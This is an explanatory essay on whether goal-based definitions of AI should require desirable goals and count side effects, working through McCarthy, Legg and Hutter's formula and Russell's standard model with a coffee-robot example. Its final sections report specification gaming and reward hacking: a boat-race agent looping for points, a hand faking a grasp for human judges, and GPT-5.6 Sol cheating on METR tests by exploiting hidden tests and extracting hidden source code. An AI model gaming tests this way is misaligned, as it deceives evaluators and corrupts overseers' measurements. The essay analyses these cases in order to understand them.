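# Whether a definition of AI should require desirable goals and account for side effects

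## What goal-based definitions of AI say and what the objection is

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of research that builds machines able to perceive, reason, learn and act, and the name is also used for the machines themselves. The field has never settled on one definition, but many of those in use are goal-based, meaning that a machine counts as more intelligent the better it achieves its goals. Critics object that this leaves out too much, because a machine may be excellent at achieving a goal that is plainly bad or that nobody meant it to have, and it may do damage while achieving a harmless one. Whether a definition of AI should exclude such cases depends on what it defines and what people want to use it for.

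### The main wordings

The computer scientist John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, defined intelligence in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". A longer arm lets a robot reach more cups, but it doesn't make the robot more intelligent under this definition, which counts only success that comes from processing information.

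Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter reached a similar definition by surveying existing ones. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), they gathered some 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers and looked for recurring features. They found that intelligence belongs to an individual agent interacting with its surroundings, involves success at some goal, and depends on how well the agent adapts when goals and surroundings change. They condensed this into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They left out learning and understanding because they considered them implicit, since an agent without them would not succeed in many environments. They also expressed the definition as a formula, which they call universal intelligence.

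An agent, in this literature, is anything that perceives its environment and acts on it, including people, robots, programs and even thermostats. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig built *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard introductory textbook, around rational agents. The first edition (Russell and Norvig, 1995) called the right action the one that makes the agent most successful, but acknowledged that this leaves open how and when to evaluate success. The third edition's chapter *Intelligent Agents* addresses this with a performance measure, a rule that scores the states the environment passes through and is normally chosen by the designer. A rational agent then selects "an action that is expected to maximize its performance measure", given what it has perceived and whatever knowledge its makers built in.

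The same chapter warns that a cleaning robot measured by the amount of dirt it sucks up in a shift can score highest by cleaning the floor, dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. Such a robot is fully rational by the definition. Russell and Norvig blame the measure, and advise designers to score what they actually want in the environment, in this case a clean floor.

In the fourth edition, the section *What Is AI?* defines a rational agent more simply, as one that "acts so as to achieve the best outcome" or, under uncertainty, the best expected one. What counts as best depends on the objective that people supply. Russell and Norvig call this approach the standard model. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) separates it from the definition of intelligence behind it, which counts a machine as intelligent "to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives". The standard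 model is the practice of building such machines and giving them a fixed objective to optimise. For example, a route planner receives a destination and a travel time for each stretch of road, and finds the fastest route. A reinforcement learning system receives a reward function, a rule that assigns points to what happens, and learns by trial which behaviour earns the most points over time. One can accept the definition and still reject the practice, which matters for how to read the objection.

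Suppose an office robot has the job of fetching coffee. Its objective, meaning whatever its makers built, told or trained it to bring about, is a full cup on the desk of the person who ordered it. This is the robot's final goal, because it isn't designed to use the cup as a step towards anything further. Reaching the kitchen is an instrumental goal, which the robot pursues because it helps deliver the cup. James Albus's definition, in Legg and Hutter's collection, includes this structure by describing success as "the achievement of behavioral subgoals that support the system's ultimate goal". The person at the desk may want the coffee only to stay awake, so the robot's final goal can be an instrumental goal for its user.

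It is not obvious that a machine has goals. Sutton (2020), in *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, ties having a goal to an observer's stance. A thermostat has the goal of keeping a room warm if that is a useful way for someone to think about it. On this view, the phrase "its objectives" in the definition already involves a person's judgement about how best to explain the machine, but not about whether the goal is good.

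### From Aristotle to expected utility

Russell traces the idea back to Aristotle, who held that "we deliberate not about ends, but about means". On this view, a person takes the end as given and works out how to reach it, a skill philosophers now call instrumental rationality. Later writers gave the idea a mathematical form. In the seventeenth century, Antoine Arnauld proposed that people should maximise expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli replaced external value, such as money, with utility, the worth of an outcome to the person. In the twentieth century, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that any agent whose preferences satisfy certain conditions acts as if it were maximising expected utility. One of these conditions is transitivity, which requires an agent that prefers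 A to B and B to C to prefer A to C.

In symbols, the expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × U(*s*),

where the sum runs over the possible resulting states *s*, P is the probability of each state given the action, and U is its utility. Let a prompt cup of coffee have a utility of 10 and no coffee 0. The coffee machine on the robot's own floor works half the time, so going there has an expected utility of 5. The café downstairs has coffee nine times in ten, but the delay lowers the utility of a cup to 7, which gives 6.3. The rational robot goes downstairs.

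The calculation gives the same result no matter who chose the numbers 10 and 7, or why. If the robot floods the café, the flood changes the result only if U assigns it a value. A designer can assign one, because U is defined over whole states of the world. Goal-based definitions therefore allow designers to count side effects and choose good goals, but critics can fairly object that the definitions do not require either.

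At least one goal-based definition now partly requires an agent to account for side effects. In 1998, David Poole and two co-authors described an intelligent agent as one that does what suits its circumstances and its goal, adapts to change, learns, and chooses well within its limits. Poole and Alan Mackworth's current textbook, in the section *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2023), adds that an intelligent agent takes into account the consequences of its actions, "including the effects on society and the environment". This addition is weaker than it may sound, because a robot that foresees it will cause a flood, gives the flood little weight and carries on would still meet the requirement.

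### Intelligence, AI systems and the field of AI

People who argue about "the definition of AI" are often defining different things. Some are defining intelligence, a property that a person, an animal or a machine can have to some degree. Others are defining AI systems, which are artefacts, as laws and technical standards mostly do. Others are defining a field of research. McCarthy defined the field as "the science and engineering of making intelligent machines, especially intelligent computer programs", and gave his goal-based definition only in answer to the next question, which was what intelligence is. *Artificial Intelligence Definitions* (2020), a short glossary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, likewise has separate entries for intelligence and for AI as a science, and a third for autonomous systems, which plan their own steps towards a goal that someone has specified.

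In 2020, the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published a special issue on defining AI. The issue discussed an article by Pei Wang, who defined intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. This definition doesn't mention goals. The commentators disagreed even about what Wang had defined. Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, objected that Wang had defined intelligence, not AI. Thórisson (2020), in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, treated "AI" as the name of a field and of some of its products. Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, preferred to define AI as a science and a set of technologies rather than a "thing" to build, and welcomed having many working definitions at once. Another reply to Wang, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, argued that success at tasks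 should play a somewhat larger role in the definition, partly because that is closer to how people apply the word "intelligence" to animals and human experts.

The newer term "artificial general intelligence", for systems about as versatile as people, has not brought agreement. Mitchell (2024), in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, reported that AI researchers dispute whether the term means anything coherent, while companies and governments make large decisions based on it. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a critic writing for the philosophy news site Daily Nous says some participants in that debate hold that autonomy matters for moral responsibility but is not part of intelligence. On that view, a system could be generally intelligent even if people supplied all its goals. The critic replies that general intelligence might still require autonomy, even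 if autonomy is not part of what general intelligence is.

The objection about goals depends heavily on whether someone is defining the field of AI or an AI system. Requiring good goals in a definition of the field is a way of saying what researchers should aim at, much as one might say that medicine aims at health. It would be odd to put the same requirement in the definition of an AI system, because a machine built for fraud would then not count as one, and a law that applied only to AI systems would not cover it.

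### What the goal-based wording was for

Earlier definitions compared machines with humans. McCarthy once described the field's aim as making machines behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human, and Marvin Minsky, another founder, spoke of tasks that would require intelligence if men did them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* calls these the standard formulations. They work badly for minds unlike ours. Legg and Hutter (2007) gave this as a reason for their project in *Universal Intelligence*, writing that the lack of a definition of intelligence is most acute for artificial systems that differ greatly from humans. A definition based on the ability to achieve goals assumes nothing about brains, language or upbringing.

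Tests modelled on people also measure the wrong things. McCarthy pointed out that children's ability to repeat back a long string of digits correlates with their other intellectual abilities, but even the most limited computer can do it. He called the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in written conversation, one-sided. He thought a machine that passes should count as intelligent, but an intelligent machine might fail because it knows too little about people. Russell and Norvig compare the test to judging aircraft by whether they can fool pigeons.

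Russell and Norvig argue that another advantage of rationality is that it is mathematically well defined, so researchers can often work backwards from it to designs that provably meet it, which is largely impossible when the target is human behaviour. McCarthy was more cautious about his own definition. Asked whether there was a solid definition of intelligence that did not depend on human intelligence, he answered "not yet", because researchers could not yet characterise in general which computational procedures should be called intelligent.

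None of these purposes requires judging the goals. A measure meant for any possible mind is easier to apply if the person using it doesn't first have to decide which goals are worthwhile. Leaving that judgement out was therefore useful, and critics who want to add it should expect a definition that is less general or less precise.

### Three separate complaints

The objection is that a goal-based definition leaves out three things: whether anyone intended the goal the machine pursues, whether that goal is desirable (worth achieving), and what side effects the machine has, meaning results that are neither the goal nor a means to it. A machine can fail on any one of these without failing on the other two, as the coffee robot shows.

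Suppose a technician mistypes a desk number, and the robot delivers a coffee to desk 14 instead of desk 41, where someone had ordered it. The colleague at desk 14 is glad to have it, and nothing else in the office changes. The robot has achieved its goal, and the goal was decent, but nobody intended the robot to have it.

Suppose an employee wants to make a rival ill and orders the robot to bring the rival a coffee with a laxative in it. The robot delivers it quietly, without spilling any. Its objective is exactly what the employee intended, so paying closer attention to the user's wishes would not help. The employee wanted the rival to become ill, so the illness is not a side effect and the fault lies in the goal.

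In the last case, someone orders an ordinary coffee for herself. The robot brings it, but leaves the kitchen tap running and ruins the floor. She intended the goal, and there is nothing wrong with wanting a coffee.

The objection about side effects holds even if a person's intentions include everything she cares about, which is how broadly Russell understands human objectives, as preferences over complete futures. On this reading, the ruined floor is another unintended goal, since she wanted both a coffee and a dry kitchen. But if the kitchen belongs to the firm next door and she does not care about it, the robot has satisfied even her broadest preferences, and the damage still does not count against it.

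### Two ways to read the objection

Each of these complaints can be about the concept of intelligence or about engineering, and critics differ on which they mean.

In *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI* (2023), the philosophers Ava Thomas Wright and Jacob Sparks consider a machine that pursues pointless ends by sophisticated and efficient means. They argue that, however well it satisfies human preferences, it is not really intelligent unless it does what there is good normative reason to do. A normative reason is a consideration that actually counts in favour of an action. If they are right, goal-based definitions are mistaken about what intelligence is. The idea has some precedent in psychology. Legg and Hutter's collection of definitions includes one by Stoddard that lists "social value" among the marks of intelligent activity, although it also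 includes one by Cyril Burt that describes intelligence as "intellectual and not emotional or moral".

Russell calls the goal-based account "a perfectly reasonable definition of intelligence" for human beings, but thinks it is a mistake to build machines according to it. People have their own objectives, so they generally benefit from being good at achieving them. A machine in the standard model has whatever objective its designers managed to specify. This does no harm in chess, because the rules fix the objective. *What Is AI?* contrasts chess with a self-driving car, where a strict goal of safety would keep the car in the garage, and any more useful goal has to balance progress against the risk of injury, the comfort of passengers and the patience of other drivers. Russell thinks that designers have very little chance of specifying such objectives completely and correctly, and that the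 errors become more dangerous as machines become more capable. When he proposes changing "the definition of AI itself", he means the definition of the field, which he wants to redirect towards machines that are provably beneficial to humans.

The two positions need different kinds of evidence. Examples of machines that did damage while optimising the wrong objective support Russell's position directly but give little support to Wright and Sparks, because someone who holds the goal-based view can call each of these machines intelligent and say it had a bad objective. Showing that such a machine lacks intelligence requires an argument about the concept of intelligence, for instance that reasoning well includes reasoning about which goals to have.

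The example of the laxative in the coffee shows most clearly how the positions differ. For Wright and Sparks, a robot that carries out the order without considering whether it is a good thing to do falls short in intelligence. Russell can call the same robot intelligent and still object to building it. Designing it to do what its user wants would not help here, because the user wants the order carried out, and Russell lists the preferences of evil individuals among the unsolved research problems.

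## A formal definition of intelligence and what it leaves out

Legg and Hutter turned their one-sentence definition into a formula, which shows exactly what a goal-based definition counts and what it ignores. They deliberately left the goal open ("What the goal is, is not specified") because people pursue different goals, and what matters is how well they choose actions that achieve them. The formula therefore had to give every agent a number without specifying a goal.

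### Building the measure

The formula describes an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. The coffee robot might observe a camera image of the corridor and respond by rolling forward. Legg and Hutter write the agent as π, a rule that gives the probability of each action after everything that has happened so far. The environment is μ, which gives the probability of each observation and reward after the same history. They place no conditions on how the agent works, so π could be a program or a person pressing keys.

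Legg and Hutter give an agent its goal through reward, a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how good the agent's situation is. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as it can, and the environment determines what earns it. Legg and Hutter chose reward over a built-in goal, which would have limited each agent to one, and over instructions, which the agent would have to understand. A dog doesn't understand instructions, but people can train it with treats, and reward works the same way.

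In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two coins will show, and receives a reward of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player eventually notices and changes its guess.

Adding up the rewards raises a question about timing. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every turn, while another averages 0.2 over 80 turns of exploration and then earns 1.0 in every turn. After 100 turns the first has about 90 points and the second 36, but after 1,000 turns the second is ahead. Legg and Hutter did not want to decide how much early rewards matter compared with late ones. They require instead that the total reward in any environment never exceeds 1, so each environment's own schedule of rewards settles the matter. The agent's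 value in an environment is then its expected total reward:

V(π, μ) = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1.

The "wide range of environments" in the definition becomes every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all have the same weight, and Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas a long random string usually can't be produced by a program much shorter than itself. An environment of complexity K gets the weight 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves the weight.

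The definition favours simplicity because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An intelligent person continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Agents that follow this principle do better on average when simple environments count for more.

Universal intelligence, written Υ, is the weighted sum:

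Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ that respect the limit on total reward. An agent that acts at random scores low. So does Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because chess is only one environment with a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Even a simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have paid off after which observations scores higher than Deep Blue. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and picks the action with the greatest expected reward.

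### Why nobody can compute the score

No program can calculate K for every environment. Finding the shortest program that produces something requires ruling out all the shorter ones, and no general method can tell which of those will ever finish running. Legg and Hutter accept this because they were offering a definition, not a test. They compare it to the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which requires the absence of every possible regularity, even though anyone checking a real sequence can look for only some of them. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a practical test by randomly sampling environment programs for a simple machine.

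A more serious difficulty is that a program's length depends on the reference machine, the universal computer that runs it. Changing the machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, but this can be enough to change how the agents rank. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct an environment where an agent never receives any reward if its first action is the one AIXI would choose, and receives the maximum reward forever if it starts with any other action. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight, and AIXI's score falls almost to zero. On another machine, an agent that does nothing scores close to the top.

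Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". They regard the machines in their proofs as unnatural, but know of no satisfactory account of what a natural one would be. Legg and Veness call the measure's dependence on the choice of reference machine perhaps its most worrying problem, though they find some hope in the sensible results from the first and only reference machine they tried.

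### A careless robot and a careful one

The formula is simple enough to work through with made-up numbers. Suppose there are only two environments. In the first, the robot earns reward for delivering coffee quickly. This environment has a complexity of 2 bits and therefore a weight of 1/4. In the second, the robot earns reward for sorting the office post, and the weight is 1/8. (Real environments would need much longer programs.)

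A careless robot leaves the kitchen tap running because going back to turn it off takes time. It earns 0.8 in the coffee environment and 0.4 in the post environment. A careful robot turns off the tap, delivers the coffee a little later and earns 0.7, and it sorts the post equally well. Their scores are

careless: 1/4 × 0.8 + 1/8 × 0.4 = 0.25

careful: 1/4 × 0.7 + 1/8 × 0.4 = 0.225.

The careless robot ranks higher because V adds up rewards, and the reward in this environment depends only on the coffee. As with expected utility, damage counts only if someone has given it a value. If the environment subtracted 0.2 for a wet floor, the careless robot would earn 0.6, score 0.20 and rank lower.

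Accidents are not always a sign of low intelligence. In an example from Legg and Hutter, a stranger lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and gives the player each one for answering "yes", but will shoot the player for answering "yes" to the thirteenth. By then "yes" is the intelligent answer given what the player knows, even though it is fatal, and someone not intelligent enough to see the pattern might survive by luck. A robot that floods a kitchen because of a hidden crack in a pipe can be excused on similar grounds. But the careless robot's low regard for the floor cannot be put down to bad luck, because the robot can see the running tap and predict what will happen.

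### Why desirable goals cannot enter

Someone has to decide how much reward each outcome earns, for example that a full cup earns 0.8 and a wet floor brings no penalty. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, acknowledge this, noting that a universe has no notion of reward for particular agents. Strictly, they write, reward is an interpretation of the state of the environment, and the most accurate model would have a separate goal system to make that interpretation. For convenience, they make the goal system part of the environment, but they do not let the agent control it, because a perfect agent could then give itself the maximum reward. As a result, every reward assignment that a program can express is part of some environment, and the formula has no term for whether an assignment is a good one.

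The sum therefore includes environments that reward opposite outcomes. One rewards the robot for bringing a colleague harmless coffee, and another rewards it for bringing her coffee with a laxative in it. Both are computable, and their programs might be almost equally long. In each, the formula scores the robot on how well it delivers the drink that earns reward.

Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, make this symmetry exact. They allow rewards to run from −1 to 1, so that environments can punish as well as reward, and pair each environment with an otherwise identical dual in which every reward has the opposite sign. They show that one can adapt a reference machine so that an environment and its dual always have the same complexity, by beginning every program with a keyword that specifies whether to read its rewards as they stand or reversed.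 On such a machine, an agent that ignores reward scores exactly zero, because whatever it gains in one environment it loses in the dual, and both count equally.

A robot scores zero if it watches the office closely, delivers coffee, turns off taps and helps anyone who trips, but does all this regardless of reward. So does a robot that skilfully trips people up regardless of reward. Neither kindness nor skill counts in these cases, because the measure tests how well an agent takes up whatever goal the reward sets. This differs slightly from Russell's wording of the idea, which is about how well a machine achieves its own objectives. A machine with one fixed goal of its own can be very good at achieving it and still do badly on this measure.

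An agent that consistently collects punishments gets a negative score, although avoiding reward that reliably takes as much skill as earning it. Leike and Hutter make the same point about the original measure, where replacing each reward *r* with 1 − *r* turns the worst possible agent into the best. Alexander and Hutter discuss ignoring the sign of the score, which would treat such an agent as intelligent and assume that it wants punishments. They note that this would fit better with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, but they regard both versions as valid.

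One way to bring desirability back in is through the choice of reference machine. Alexander and Hutter suggest that one could measure chess intelligence by picking a machine on which chess environments have the shortest programs. Similarly, one could pick a machine that gives most of the weight to environments where damage reduces reward. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) shows that a suitable machine can make any single environment determine an agent's score almost entirely.

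However, picking a machine for its moral results has serious drawbacks. It would build in the values of the person who picked it, and Legg and Hutter based the measure on computation precisely to avoid favouring one culture or species. There is also a mathematical problem. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) proves that if a weighted measure of this kind lacks the symmetry between agents and their duals, at least one agent that treats reward and punishment alike will get a score other than zero. The measure would then credit or penalise an agent for something other than its ability to pursue the goal it is given.

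### The ability to avoid harm and the disposition to avoid it

The best reply to the example of the careless robot is that it leaves out most of the environments in the sum. Some computable environments penalise wet floors, and an agent that cannot keep a floor dry will lose reward in them. Suppose a third environment, with a weight of 1/16, rewards coffee but deducts points for a flood. The careless robot earns 0.1 there and the careful one 0.7, which is enough to reverse their ranking.

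Another robot is selective. It leaves the tap running until a flood reduces its reward, and from then on it turns the tap off. In the third environment it earns 0.6, because it has to lose some points before it learns.

| Robot | Coffee (1/4) | Post (1/8) | Coffee with a penalty for floods (1/16) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.256 |
| Careful | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.269 |
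| Selective | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.288 |

The selective robot gets the highest score, even though it floods the kitchen in the environment where flooding is unpenalized. The reply is therefore right that a high scorer must be able to avoid side effects when they reduce its reward, but it may still cause them when they don't. In the coffee environment, avoiding side effects takes time and earns no reward, so any agent that does so lowers its score.

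Before a robot has any evidence about how floods affect its reward, the formula gives it no general reason to turn off the tap to be safe. The sum includes environments that take points away for floods, but also environments that give points for them, and the programs for the second kind need be little or no longer than those for the first. The robot therefore has no general reason to expect that damage will reduce its reward.

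The reply also depends on how much the relevant environments count toward the score. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but performance in environments of up to 100 bits determines almost the whole score. A realistic office, with plumbing and a firm next door, would surely need a far longer program. An agent could therefore do badly in every such office and lose almost none of its score. A high score is good evidence that an agent can avoid harm in very simple settings, but weaker evidence that it can do so in the settings people worry about.

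Researchers who evaluate today's AI systems similarly distinguish between capabilities, which are what a system can do, and propensities, which are what it tends to do (*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, 2026). *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) gives the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but consistently favours one gender or age group. The system could produce the best assignment but fails to because of this bias.

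They argue that the two need different mathematics. For an ability, more is never worse, so the chance of success on a task rises steadily with it. For a propensity, too much can be as bad as too little. They illustrate this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, at $15, but a reckless system picks the third and an overcautious one the first. Their formula, slightly simplified, is

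P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)),

where θ is the strength of the propensity, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, a sets how sharply success falls off at the limits, and A scales the peak to 1. If there is no upper limit, the last factor becomes 1 and what remains is a standard formula for ability.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested this on six families of language models, after shifting the models' propensities in either direction. They studied four, including risk aversion and a willingness to make claims about things one doesn't know. Estimates from one set of tasks predicted the models' behaviour on others, and capabilities and propensities together predicted it better than either alone. None of the four was a tendency to avoid harm, so the study supports the general distinction but not any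 claim about how careful the models are.

The method also has a limit. It infers a propensity from success and failure at tasks, but Romero-Alvarado and colleagues note that the propensity doesn't affect the outcome of some tasks. The coffee robot's task is an example, because the coffee arrives whether or not the robot is careful. Someone who wanted to know if it was careful would therefore have to check the kitchen floor for water, not just count successful deliveries. An engineer could include the state of the floor in the score, for instance with an impact measure, a formula that penalises an agent for changing its surroundings, but the robot would then once again be avoiding floods because its reward depends on it.

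Legg and Hutter would probably not see the absence of carefulness from their definition as a flaw. When critics asked why it ignores consciousness, emotion, free will and love, Legg and Hutter answered that they aimed to build powerful and flexible machines, and that such properties matter to that aim only so far as they measurably affect performance. The same answer could apply to carefulness. It is consistent, and it shows that they were defining a kind of power. Someone deciding whether to let a machine into the kitchen also needs to know how careful it is.

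### Where goals come from

In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) find the definition's assumptions reasonable for practical purposes but too narrow for a theory of general intelligence. The definition assumes an agent with a clear boundary, an environment that exists independently of the agent, and a goal that makes some states better than others. A goal gives the agent a problem, but Weinbaum and Veitas argue that general intelligence starts earlier, with forming or identifying the problem.

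The coffee order illustrates their point. The person at the desk wants coffee because she is drowsy, and she may be drowsy because the room is stuffy. A robot that noticed the stale air and opened a window would have found a better problem to solve than the one it was given. Under the formula, this would not raise the robot's score unless the environment happened to reward it.

Weinbaum and Veitas also consider whether a "universal goal" could remove the need to choose a goal. They call the idea absurd, because any action that served one part of such a goal would harm another part. Legg and Hutter can answer that they never ask an agent to pursue all goals at once, since each environment has its own reward and the formula only adds up the results. Still, the argument helps explain why Alexander and Hutter's agents score zero when they ignore reward. No way of behaving is good for every goal,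 so an agent has to learn which goal applies.

In the formula, the environment's response can depend on the entire history, so the environment can include people who change their minds about the agent, as long as some program could calculate the probabilities. The critics therefore go too far when they claim that the definition excludes environments containing other intelligent agents, whose goals may take shape only as the agents interact. Their complaint that the agent never sets the standard by which it is scored is more defensible.

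Instead of a measure, Weinbaum and Veitas propose "open-ended intelligence", the process through which agents, their boundaries and their goals come into being. They ask what it means to become intelligent. They concede that nobody can ever speak of the idea clearly, and it gives no way to rank two robots. It also doesn't make the goals any better, because a robot that forms its own problems may decide that the room is stuffy, but may equally decide that the people in the corridor are in its way.

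## Goals that are intended and goals that are pursued

Legg and Hutter's formula gives every agent the goal of collecting the environment's reward. The ordinary version of the definition, that a machine is intelligent to the extent that it achieves its goals, doesn't specify what those goals are. They could be the ones people intended, the ones they wrote down, the ones the machine's training rewarded, or the ones that best explain its behavior. These often coincide, but when they differ, a machine can achieve its goals in one sense and fail in another.

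### Four meanings of "its goals"

Suppose a woman at desk 41 orders a coffee from the office robot. Her intended goal is a hot coffee that she can drink. The stated goal, written on the order form, is a full cup of coffee on desk 41. The robot learned by trial and error, earning a point whenever a sensor in the desk registered the weight of a full cup, so the rewarded goal is that weight on that desk. Desk 41 stood by the window throughout the training, and the robot learned to put a full cup of something on the desk by the window. This is its pursued goal, the one that best predicts what it will do next.

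So far, "objective" has covered both the stated goal and the rewarded goal. Suppose the robot brings a hot coffee on Monday. On Tuesday it brings a coffee that has stood in the kitchen since Monday, and on Wednesday it brings a cup of water. By Thursday the woman has moved to the other side of the room, taking desk 41 and its sensor with her, and the robot leaves a hot coffee on the desk that now stands by the window.

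| Delivery | Intended goal | Stated goal | Rewarded goal | Pursued goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: hot coffee | achieved | achieved | achieved | achieved |
| Tuesday: cold coffee | missed | achieved | achieved | achieved |
| Wednesday: water | missed | missed | achieved | achieved |
| Thursday: coffee at the window | missed | missed | missed | achieved |

"The robot achieves its goals" is true of all four deliveries if "goals" means the goals it pursues, but only of Monday's if it means the intended ones. Two people could agree on every fact about Wednesday, including what was in the cup, and still disagree about whether the robot succeeded. The intended goal can also differ from the stated one. If the robot spills a little and the woman is happy with half a cup, she gets what she intended although the robot misses the stated goal.

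### Specification gaming

Wednesday's cup of water is a case of specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They compare it to a student who copies someone else's homework to get the right answers and learns nothing.

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes a well-known example from OpenAI, which was training reinforcement learning agents on video games. One of the games was CoastRunners, a boat race. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect how well a player raced, and included the game in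 an internal benchmark.

The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit each one just as it reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. On average, it scored 20 per cent higher than human players.

So the agent beat people at the rewarded goal but didn't complete the intended one. Krakovna and colleagues think it can be appropriate to judge an agent by either goal. Someone developing learning algorithms and testing them on games needn't care whether the agent exploits a loophole, and can take an ingenious exploit as a good sign, but the same ingenuity is a problem for someone who wants the task done. They give the example of a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so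 the agent turned the red block upside down.

Algorithms can rank in opposite orders depending on whether they are judged by the intended goal or the one they pursue. Krakovna and colleagues point out that when a specification is slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit the error, while a poorer one misses it and ends up closer to what the designer wanted. If "intelligent" meant "achieves the intended goal", improving an algorithm's ability to search for solutions could therefore make it less intelligent. That would be odd for a measure of intelligence, though sensible for a measure of usefulness.

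An agent can still pursue an unintended goal when human approval replaces the written rule. In one experiment that Krakovna and colleagues describe, people judged whether a simulated hand had grasped an object, and the agent learned to hover the hand between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding the object. The rewarded goal was for a person to think the hand had grasped the object, which is closer to the intended goal but still different from it.

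Today's language models seem to vary in how readily they learn such behaviour. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, built to study when models learn to earn reward by exploiting loopholes. The researchers found it harder than expected to produce this behaviour through reinforcement learning. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to carry a habit of exploiting loopholes from one coding problem to another. When they trained models on examples instead, the GPT-OSS family generalised the habit much more readily.

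### How cheating changed a measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, specification gaming made it hard to say how capable one of OpenAI's models was. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, was testing GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains the procedure. The model attempts more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR records how consistently it completes each one and estimates the length of task it can complete half the time. The length is the time a person would need, so a horizon of ten hours doesn't mean the model works for ten hours without stopping, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

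METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, some of GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions included exploits that revealed information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

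METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model cheats. This gives GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. If the cheating runs count as successes, the estimate is over 270 hours, which Transformer describes as nearly seven weeks of full-time work. If METR discards those runs, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

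The same behavior can produce different horizon estimates depending on how cheating is scored. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves four properly, passes three by cheating and fails the other three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 4/10, or 40%, so its horizon is probably shorter than 20 hours. If the cheating runs are left out, the rate is 4/7, or 57%, and the horizon is probably longer than 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 7/10, or 70%, and the horizon is longer still.

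Choosing between the figures therefore means choosing which goal to score. The estimate of 11.3 hours scores the model on the intended goal, which is to solve the task in the way the people who set it expected. Part of that goal was stated, because the tasks ruled out some strategies, but the rest was assumed, since nobody can write a rule against a bug they haven't noticed. The estimate of over 270 hours scores the model on getting a passing result by any means, which corresponds to the number of targets hit in CoastRunners. More data could narrow the confidence intervals, but METR would still have to choose which goal to use.

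METR has to know what the task-setters intended before it can tell which runs to discard as cheating, so discarding them does not avoid the choice. Doing so also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval became so wide.

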